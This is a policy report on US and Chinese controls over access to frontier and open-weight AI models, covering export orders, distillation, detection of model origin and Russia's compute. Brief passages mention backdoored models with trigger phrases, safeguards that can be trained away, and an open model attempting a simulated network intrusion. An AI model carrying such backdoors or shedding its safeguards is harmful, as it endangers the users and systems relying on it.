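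No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order's weak legal basis made little difference to its effect, because a company in Anthropic's position will comply before it challenges the order. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, by Spencer Fane's account, and its executives faced criminal penalties if they misjudged the law.

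### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

An online service typically knows a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, none of which establishes nationality. A French engineer in Boston and an American colleague connect from the same building, perhaps through the same company account, but the order barred only the French engineer. It also covered exports to any destination, so Anthropic would have had to know both its users' locations and their legal status. Checking passports would not have been enough, because a foreigner with permanent residence in the United States does not count as a "foreign person".

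Business customers make this harder. If a bank buys access for 5,000 employees, only the bank knows which of them are foreign. If a software company builds Fable 5 into its own product, Anthropic may see one customer where there are thousands of users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

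With months to prepare, Anthropic could have checked users' documents, as banks do when someone opens an account. It has since announced identity verification for certain users so that it can comply with future export rules, according to Techzine's *U.S. determines who gets access to the most powerful AI models*. That would let Americans keep access next time, but it would also make another order easier to issue. Much of the pressure to end the June order came from American companies that had lost the models too, so an order that cut off only foreigners would have fewer opponents in Washington.

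### OpenAI's limited release

In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release.

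On June 26 about 20 companies, each approved by the government, got access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that the arrangement should not become permanent because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, including those abroad. The administration soon cleared a wide release for July 9, about two weeks after the partners got access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

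President Trump's executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Anthropic's experience made the scheme less voluntary in practice. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

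### The companies' own bans

American developers were turning away Chinese customers long before June 2026, without being ordered to. OpenAI does not offer its services in China and blocks requests from there. Anthropic went further in 2025 and barred firms more than half-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve, which excludes Chinese-owned firms wherever they are.

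In July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that the United States accuses of links to the Chinese military. Both sellers confirmed the sales, and The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* explains that they were legal. A rule based on location allows sales to these subsidiaries because they are in Singapore, whereas Anthropic's rule based on ownership would block them. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* reports that OpenAI said it had already suspended access for users affiliated with Alibaba the month before. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the affair revived an American debate about restricting AI models in the same way as advanced chips.

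The evidence developers have about a customer can mislead them. A request's internet address shows where it enters the network, which may not be where the person is. A Chinese company can send requests through a rented server in Tokyo, and blocking every rented server would also block the many ordinary businesses that run their software on one. Payment details show which bank issued a card or holds an account, but a foreign affiliate or an agent can pay on someone else's behalf.

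Ownership records are the best evidence but the most expensive to check. A developer can ask a large customer for them and trace the chain of shareholders, much as a data-centre operator must under the November rule. It can't afford to do that for every student and freelancer who signs up with a card. The 50% threshold leaves another gap, because a Chinese company that owns 45% of a Singapore business and chooses its managers may control it without reaching the threshold.

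Resellers weaken all of these checks. Many companies buy access to a model and resell it inside their own products, so the developer sees an acceptable customer and has to rely on that customer to check its own users. Unlike a chip supplier, though, the developer can watch how its product is used. Thousands of accounts sending similar questions around the clock look different from thousands of people. The developer can close suspicious accounts the same day, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled chip. But the people behind those accounts can open new ones, so the checks make access harder without ending it.

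### Turning answers into a rival model

Distillation makes leaks like these more serious. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, stores the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. The weaker model gets examples that are far better than most of what is on the internet, particularly for long tasks such as finding and fixing a fault in a big program. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

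Buying a model's answers to train a copy costs far less than building a leading model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers charge by the *token*, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. OpenAI charges $5 per million tokens sent and $30 per million received for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. At those prices, a question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 2,000 costs 6.5 cents, and 16 million such exchanges cost about $1 million.

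The most specific public accusation came in February 2026, when Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had denied a similar charge in 2025, when its researchers told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that some text gathered from the web would have been written by other AI systems.

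Even if Anthropic's count is right, it does not show how much the three companies' models gained from the exchanges. At 3,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges come to 450 million tokens, a tiny amount beside the trillions used to pretrain a leading model. But distilled examples usually go into the later stages of training, where good material is scarce and a small amount can have a large effect. Outsiders cannot determine the gain by examining a finished model, because Chinese developers do not publish their full training data. Two models may also give similar answers because they learned from similar text.

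Indirect evidence suggests that distillation helps but is not enough by itself. Training on another model's answers still takes compute, which DeepSeek is reportedly short of. Distillation also doesn't explain how Chinese developers run their models so cheaply, which depends on engineering that the answers don't reveal.

A developer that learns from a stronger model's answers tends to stay behind that model, because it has to wait for the model's release, collect the answers and then train on them. Cutting off access could widen the American lead somewhat by making Chinese developers find more of the improvements themselves. They would keep everything they had already learned, since the answers are on their own machines.

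### What a cutoff takes away

The June order shows how quickly a customer can lose an American model. Legion told the court that each day of the order disrupted its product and left its engineers idle, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Anthropic's older models were still available, so most customers switched to a somewhat worse model. An order covering every model from every American developer would leave a company that had built its business on them without that option.

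Cutting off access to American models would do much less to a Chinese developer, whose own models would keep running. When Anthropic tested the technique that had prompted the order, it found that several less capable models could produce the same results, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. For 18 days the government kept Fable 5 from American and allied users, while anyone could still use Kimi K2.7. That delay, and the delay of about two weeks in GPT-5.6's public release, were also short compared with the months by which Chinese models trail American ones.

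As with the caps on chips, each cutoff also gives customers a reason to prepare for the next. Spencer Fane advises companies to make suppliers show that they can switch to another model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the June order a "kill switch". Open-weight models are an obvious replacement, and many of the best ones are Chinese.

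Withholding a model has more effect when no other model can match it. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Restricting such a model to a short list of approved users denies a rival a capability it cannot get elsewhere, for as long as the lead lasts and nobody steals the weights. Few ordinary customers lose anything, because they never had access. But the restriction depends on the approved organisations being secure. Semafor reported that American officials worried about links between China and one Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company.

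## Blocking Chinese models that anyone can download

Washington could have Fable 5 switched off within hours, but it cannot do the same to a model whose weights have been published. Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and soon afterwards published the weights, which take up about 1.56 terabytes. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and neither Moonshot nor any government can recall a copy once it has been downloaded.

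### What the owner of a copy can do

People who hold a copy can share it or alter it until it is hard to recognise. *Quantisation* stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on fewer chips, and *fine-tuning* trains the model further on the owner's data. Both change the file, and the owner can then rename it. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. The UAE built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, according to The National Law Review, so a rule against "Chinese models" would have to settle whether K2 Think is one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* reports that copies circulate on several websites and file-sharing networks. A company can also run a copy in a data centre with no outside connection, where regulators are unlikely to notice it.

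Running a model is harder than downloading it. Mozilla, the non-profit that makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, lists 64 or more AI chips in its set-up for serving Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The minimum is eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the best overall, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The models hardest for a government to block are therefore the weaker ones, which run on a machine in an office. Most people who want the strongest ones have to rent them from a hosting company, and many of those companies are American.

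### How much people use them

OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to hundreds of models, publishes the most detailed usage figures, counted in tokens. In May 2026 its customers used the top American developers' models about as much as the top Chinese developers' models, according to Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled. That would give the Chinese models about 64% of the two groups' combined tokens (3 ÷ 4.67), close to the 61% of all tokens that The National Law Review reports for mid-2026. Chinese models have led since then, taking the first three places in October, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), and the first four in the 30 days to November 18, according to the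 Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Shares of tokens exaggerate the commercial importance of cheap models. In July, DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. If every Chinese token on OpenRouter were priced like DeepSeek's and every American one like Fable 5's, a 61% share of tokens would bring in less than 3% of the revenue. Real prices vary more, but closed models did receive 96% of OpenRouter customers' spending on models between May and September 2025.

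OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare prices and switch easily. Its rankings overstate the Chinese share by leaving out people who use the ChatGPT or Gemini apps and companies that buy directly from OpenAI. They also leave out companies that run Qwen on their own servers, which has the opposite effect. Customers who go directly to Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, are missing too, and SemiAnalysis reports that Fireworks handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day. The rankings classify models by the developer's nationality, so a request for Kimi counts as Chinese even if it runs on an American company's server in Virginia.

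Another measure comes from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Qwen models have passed a billion downloads, and about 40% of the new derivative models on the site start from Qwen. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), put Chinese models at 17.1% of the site's downloads and American ones at 15.8%, while Rhodium Group's count for 2025 showed a much wider Chinese lead. The two counts presumably cover different periods or different sets of models. Neither includes downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. The figure for derivatives counts every model equally, whether it is a hobbyist's forgotten experiment or one that a bank depends on.

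Microsoft's January 2026 estimates put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, all places where American AI companies do little or no business. Microsoft infers such figures from anonymised data about devices that run its software, so they mainly measure use of DeepSeek's own app and website. They would not include a Kenyan company that runs DeepSeek's weights inside a product with another name.

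### How far behind the models are

The closer a Chinese model is to an American one in ability, the better a substitute it is. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the gap in April 2026 by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in five fields, including mathematics and hacking. CAISI's method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the model's chance of success depends on the difference between the two. When the scores are equal, the model succeeds half the time.

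DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. CAISI (2026) concluded that American models had reached DeepSeek's level about eight months earlier.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. The two results differ mainly on tests that developers could not have prepared for. V4 Pro scored 97% on a well-known mathematics contest, almost level with GPT-5.5's 100%, but on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it probably didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller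 gap for Z.ai. It rated GLM-5.2, released in June, level with an American model from December overall and with one from February at hacking.

Other researchers have used different measures. Epoch AI compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on its own index of general ability. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests skills useful for cyberattacks. Barry measured the same skills for Epoch AI in November, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) describes how the engineer Sebastian Raschka took the score of each major open-weight release and looked up when a closed model had first reached it.

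| Measured by | What they compared | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, first months of 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Leading open models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
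| Barry, November 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Major open-weight releases since May 2024 | mostly 2 to 6 months |

The choice of test can also change the apparent trend. On September 1 the best open model was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. In late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Anthropic had improved its model, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests and added one for made-up answers, on which Chinese models did badly. Raschka keeps using one old version of the index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released only 64 days earlier. But the strongest models may bunch together near the top of an old test, which makes it harder to tell them apart.

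Even if the longest of these estimates is right, customers would still have a capable product. In December 2026, a model eight months behind would match the best American models from April, which companies were paying high prices to use at the time.

In July, Chinese models were well behind American ones in hacking, the ability that matters most to American security officials. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to conquer. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. CAISI points out that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, so stronger ones would help little.

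### Where American companies could refuse a model

American companies run many of the services through which people find, rent and buy these models. Any of these companies could refuse to carry a Chinese model, by choice or under orders.

| Who refuses | What it would stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face | New downloads from the site | Downloads elsewhere, and every existing copy |
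| Cloud companies that offer models ready to use | Easy access to the largest models | Customers loading their own copies, and foreign hosts |
| App stores | New installations of the developer's own app | The developer's website, and other apps that use the model |
| Corporate buyers | Use by their staff and suppliers | Models hidden inside software they buy |
| Government agencies | Use on official systems | All private use |

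Outside the United States, refusals by model-sharing sites and cloud companies to host Chinese models would have the most effect. A developer in Nairobi who gets models from Hugging Face and runs them on Amazon's servers depends on two American companies. That developer could still download Qwen from Alibaba and rent chips from a local host, though both take more effort. App stores and payment companies could also restrict individual users to some extent. Tom's Hardware notes that users can hide their location with a VPN, but that missing apps and blocked payments are harder to get around.

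Many American companies would lose by refusing Chinese models. Airbnb uses Qwen for its customer-service agent. Anysphere built the Composer 2 model for its coding tool Cursor on a version of Kimi, and DoorDash, a food-delivery company, sends some internal tasks to Kimi. SpaceX, which owns the American developer xAI, has since bought Anysphere and would have to rebuild Composer 2 if Washington banned Kimi. Nvidia lists GLM-5.2 in its model catalogue and sells chips that companies use to run open models.

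The cost of switching may be smaller than these companies suggest. CAISI found an American model, GPT-5.4 mini, that is about as capable and as cheap as DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. The tenfold savings that people quote come from comparing Chinese models with the most expensive American ones. But GPT-5.4 mini is closed, so a company that moved to it could no longer run the model on its own machines or retrain it freely. American open-weight models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, allow both. In July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described the powerful American alternatives as limited at best. The gap has since narrowed among small models, and in November Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, tied with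 a comparable Qwen model.

### Whether a cloud company can tell which model a customer runs

A cloud company knows which model it is running when a customer picks one from its catalogue, but usually not when a customer rents bare chips and loads its own files. The company could compute a *hash*, a short code derived from a file's contents, for each file on its disks and compare it with the hashes of known Chinese models. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so the check would miss a model that had been quantised or fine-tuned. It would also miss a model whose files the customer had encrypted.

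Fine-tuning usually leaves the arrangement of a model's layers unchanged, so that arrangement can reveal the model's origin. But the cloud company would have to examine customers' data to see it, which its contracts normally restrict. If the customer offers the model to the public, outsiders can compare its answers with those of the suspected original. Similar answers suggest a Chinese origin but, as with distillation, do not prove it.

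*Confidential computing* prevents the cloud company from inspecting what a customer runs. The hardware isolates the customer's program and encrypts its data whenever they leave the protected area, and the cloud company's administrators cannot get the keys. Nvidia has offered this on its data-centre chips since the H100. Hospitals and banks want it to protect their records, but it hides a model's weights just as well. The cloud company can still see how much computing the customer uses, but it cannot tell from that whether the customer is running Kimi K3 or an American model of similar size.

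The technology could also help a government enforce a ban. A protected chip can issue an *attestation*, a signed report on the software loaded into it, which customers use to check that nobody has tampered with the machine. A government could order cloud companies to demand these reports, including a hash of the model's weights, and to run only models on an approved list. But such a list would be far more intrusive than a ban on a few developers, because every American company that fine-tuned a model would have to register each new version.

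### The legal tools

The Entity List restricts what a listed organisation receives. It doesn't restrict downloading that organisation's models, and American export rules generally don't cover published software. Z.ai is already on the list, yet Nvidia includes its GLM-5.2 model in its catalogue and Coinbase uses it. A source told Axios that listing more Chinese developers would effectively stop Americans from accessing their models without a licence. If so, it would probably be because Americans were being cautious, since an engineer who sent technical help to a listed developer could break the law.

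The Commerce Department can do more under a 2019 executive order that lets it ban transactions in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control. In June 2024 it used this power against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, which had to stop selling in the United States and, from late September, stop updating existing customers' software. Customers could keep using the software without penalty. Antivirus software loses much of its value without updates, so the ban still affected existing users, but a model's weights keep working indefinitely. A comparable ban on a Chinese model would have to forbid American companies to host it or build it into their products. The department might try to apply such a ban to American cloud companies' data centres abroad, since the order covers people and property under American jurisdiction. Countries that allow the model would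 then have a reason to object.

Presidents can also block dealings with foreign companies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) after declaring a national emergency. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese developers that had distilled American models. Sanctions on Moonshot would stop Americans from paying for its service, but a company that downloads the weights may pay Moonshot nothing.

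IEEPA also bars presidents from using it to regulate trade in "information or informational materials" in any format. Federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. Defenders of open models could argue that published weights are like a book or a compact disc, which the exemption protects. The government could answer that weights are a working tool, more like software than a publication. No court has settled the matter. A Kaspersky-style ban would meet the same objection, because the 2019 order rests on the same act. The department avoided part of the problem with Kaspersky by leaving purely informational services, such as training, out of the ban. Congress could avoid the exemption altogether by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. That law made app stores and hosting companies liable, and the Supreme Court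 upheld it in January 2025.

The government needs much less authority to control what it buys. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 allows it to remove risky technology from agencies' systems. It could reach a larger group by requiring federal contractors to avoid Chinese models too, and lawmakers have proposed barring them from using DeepSeek. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that consultant Paul Triolo lists federal contracting among the possible bases for a wider order, along with a ban limited to critical infrastructure.

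Liability and disclosure rules would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. In 2025 the White House considered an order allowing American companies to host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Few cloud companies would sign such a guarantee, because nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and rule out hidden behaviour. A disclosure rule would make companies state publicly that they use Chinese AI, so that customers, journalists and members of Congress could respond.

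MacCarthy proposes requiring cloud companies, GitHub and Hugging Face to confirm that a foreign open model has passed American safety tests before hosting it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) similarly proposes that all models, Chinese or not, earn market access by passing tests on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Testing what an open model can do could be useful, but testing its refusals would mean little because anyone who downloads the model can train them away.

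### What Washington has done

In 2025 the administration worked on four measures against Chinese open models. Besides the liability order, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List and circulated draft rules based on its supply-chain powers. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory discouraging American companies from using Chinese AI. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four, according to Axios. In June 2026 the administration reportedly decided against listing DeepSeek and about 100 other companies to protect its trade truce with Beijing, according to MEXC's *DeepSeek escapes US blacklist as Trump prioritizes China trade truce* (2026).

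Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban the following month. Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world, as Lawfare reported, and some officials who had resisted restrictions had left. David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months those developers or their allies proposed a way to ban open models. In late July more than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed an open letter in support of open models. The humorous Chinese blog FuneralAI argues in *Open Models are the United Front of AI* that few signatories would have defended K3 if it had been closed. That seems right, since companies that sell chips and cloud services earn money when customers run a free model.

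No ban followed. A White House framework for testing new models before release explicitly does not restrict open models once they are out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). One person familiar with the government's discussions expected procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure, an approach "slower and more durable" than a ban.

The procurement rules came first. On July 24 the Homeland Security Department ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. The order became public only on October 19. It also covers other companies' tools built with DeepSeek's technology, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not apply to national security systems, which fall under separate authorities. According to ExecutiveGov's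 *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), the department's reasons were that DeepSeek keeps data on servers in China, collects personal details when people open accounts, and has an iPhone app with critical security flaws.

Those reasons apply to DeepSeek's app and website. An agency that ran the weights on its own servers would send nothing to China. The department says the models themselves may also contain malware or other weaknesses, but it cites flaws in the app as evidence. A model could contain a hidden instruction, such as one to write insecure code when it sees a certain phrase, and a ban on government use would guard against that. However, the order names only DeepSeek, and Reuters had reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The direct effect on DeepSeek is also small. Several agencies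 had blocked it long before, and the Agriculture Department counted one attempt to open it in about five months of 2025, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*.

In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials saw this as a way to discourage companies from using the models without imposing new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

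A disclosure rule would need a definition of a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian owner of the Reuters news agency, uses a version of Qwen that it has "substantially retrained" and runs on its own infrastructure. A broad definition would cover that version, but a narrow one would let companies avoid disclosure by fine-tuning a Chinese model. Many companies also don't know which models their software suppliers use. The officials want companies to switch to American models. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told *Global Times* that companies might switch to more expensive models without getting better service.

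### China's own limits on supply

China could stop the flow of new models more effectively than the United States could, because the developers are under its jurisdiction. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers Chinese companies that install restricted models on servers abroad, but not foreigners who use them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported.

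The exemption protects models that people have already downloaded, but a new model is not public until its developer publishes it. If the ministry treats publication as an export, even a simplified licensing process would let officials stop a release they disliked.

China may go further with its strongest models. MacCarthy wrote in July that it was moving towards requiring developers to keep their most capable models closed and give access only to approved users, because its leaders feared the United States could turn the models against Chinese networks. But an official action plan from the World AI Conference that month called for more sharing of open-source AI.

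Some Chinese developers are already delaying or withholding the release of model weights for their own reasons. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Alibaba, whose earlier Qwen models spread widely, released its larger Qwen 4 model only as a closed service.

If China's best models became closed, the United States could exclude them more easily. Customers would have to connect to the servers of a Chinese company or a host it had authorised, and Washington could order American app stores, payment firms and cloud companies not to help. The Diffusion Framework, an unenforced American rule, could also apply. It put export controls on the weights of advanced closed models, including models trained abroad in facilities built around American chips, but not on published weights. The framework's text was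 still in the regulations in July 2026, according to The National Law Review, and officials could revive it without notice. A foreign government using a closed Chinese model would depend on Beijing's permission, just as one using a closed American model depends on Washington's.

Copies already in circulation would keep working but fall further behind closed models. Mozilla estimates that the length of task leading closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months, and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. If open releases stopped and that pace continued, the best open model would be 16.4 months behind after a year. That is almost three doublings, so closed models would handle tasks about eight times as long as the best open model could.

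## Russia after American suppliers withdrew

The United States has restricted China's access to AI technology, but Russia comes closer to a full cutoff. American suppliers of chips, software and cloud services stopped selling in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Russian companies have had more than four years to adapt.

### What stopped, and when

Chip suppliers withdrew first. The United States and the European Union restricted sales of semiconductors and advanced computing equipment to Russia, and Nvidia stopped supplying the country almost immediately, according to RFE/RL (2025), a broadcaster funded by the US government. TSMC, whose factories use American technology, also stopped, which hurt Russia's own chip designers. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* explains that Russian companies designed the Elbrus and Baikal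 processors but relied on TSMC to make them. More than 300,000 finished or partly finished processors were stuck in Taiwan, which banned exports of practically all modern processors to Russia in June 2022. The Russian government looked into moving production to the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, but they were unwilling because they feared American sanctions.

Cloud services took longer to disappear. In March 2022 Microsoft, Amazon and Google stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers. Two years later Microsoft and Amazon began suspending existing corporate accounts, after the EU banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to Russian companies. A similar American ban on cloud services and technical support for such software took effect in September 2024. The withdrawal affected chatbots less, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have never officially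 offered ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in Russia.

### The chips Russia has

There are only rough estimates of Russia's AI compute. The Russian IT company T1 estimates that commercial data centres have the equivalent of just over 10,000 Nvidia A100s and that companies have about 8,000 more on their own premises, according to CNews' *«Т1»: Вычислительной инфраструктурой для ИИ обеспечена только каждая десятая организация* (2026). An A100 performs about a third as many 8-bit calculations per second as Nvidia's newer H100, so the total is about 5,700 H100-equivalents. OpenAI was using about 300 times as much at the end of 2025.

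T1's figure may be too low. An insider told RFE/RL that Sber, a state-owned bank and one of Russia's two main AI developers, had acquired around 9,000 AI chips since February 2022, though this number is unconfirmed. If they were all H100s, Sber alone would have more compute than T1 estimated for the whole country. But even ten times T1's estimate would be less than 0.3% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

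Russia's best-known AI machines date from before the invasion. In November 2021, three supercomputers at the internet company Yandex and one at Sber ranked 19th, 36th, 40th and 43rd in the world, according to RUSSOFT's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021). The June 2026 ranking by TOP500 (2026) puts the same four, still running on A100s, at 101st, 134th, 161st and 167th. Two machines in Kazakhstan with newer H200 chips rank 104th and 122nd. But owners choose whether to submit their machines, and a company with smuggled chips has good reason not to, so Russia may have newer clusters that do not appear in the ranking.

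Newer chips do reach Russia. The newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that customers of the Russian hosting company Reg.Oblako rent H100s and H200s, both of which Nvidia released after it stopped supplying the country. According to ServerNews' *Спрос на GPU-инфраструктуру в России за год взлетел в шесть раз* (2026), Reg.Oblako found that use of rented AI chips rose about sixfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. But about 63% of customers used the RTX A4000, a modest workstation card. Industry experts say such cards are plentiful, while the powerful chips needed to train large models are scarce.

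Russia also spends little on AI servers. A manager at the server maker Yadro estimated that Russian customers spent about 60 billion roubles (roughly $760 million) on them in 2025, according to CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026). Another manufacturer put the figure at 30 to 40 billion roubles. Anthropic's order for Google-designed chips was worth about 28 times the Yadro estimate. Russian manufacturers assemble some of the servers sold in Russia, all with foreign AI chips. In October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI chips in systems that run critical infrastructure because no Russian ones were available, CNews reported.

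### Russian models and Chinese ones

Sber and Yandex both say that they train models from scratch, but the evidence comes mainly from the companies themselves. In November 2026 Sber released its GigaChat 4 model and published the weights under the MIT licence. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* reports Sber's own test results, in which GigaChat 4 beat Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 in Russian conversation by 86 points to 82 and tied with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on general tasks. Sber compared it with Chinese models and one from France's Mistral, but with no American ones. In April, CAISI had estimated that another DeepSeek model was about eight months behind the leading American models, so matching DeepSeek would still leave GigaChat well behind them.

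Yandex has used Chinese weights in at least one model. In July 2026 Sber's chief executive, German Gref, told the upper house of parliament that Yandex was only fine-tuning Qwen, which Yandex denied. iPhones.ru's *Герман Греф заявил, что Яндекс дообучает (китайский) Qwen, и это не радует* cites a Kommersant report that Yandex built its earlier YandexGPT 5 Pro from a Qwen model's weights and then trained it on its own data. Starting from those weights made some experiments up to 20 times faster.

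In September Yandex released Alice AI Foundation, which it says it trained from scratch without foreign components. The newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reports that the model has 80 billion weights, or parameters, but that only 3 billion are active at a time. This design greatly reduces the compute needed. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for every token of text, and Yandex used 18 trillion tokens:

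6 × 3 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ calculations

Two thousand A100s running at 40% of their top speed could train a model like Yandex's in about two weeks. Yandex's three supercomputers in the TOP500 ranking contain more than 3,000. The chip shortage therefore does not stop Russian companies from training such a model, but a much larger one would occupy their machines for far longer. A Sber spokesperson dismissed Yandex's model as compact and said that a country's place in the AI race depends on flagship models with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters.

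Other Russian developers openly build on foreign models. T-Bank, a large digital bank, based its models on Qwen and says this can save up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch, according to The Russia Program. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russian developers also adapt the American Llama and French Mistral models for government and military use.

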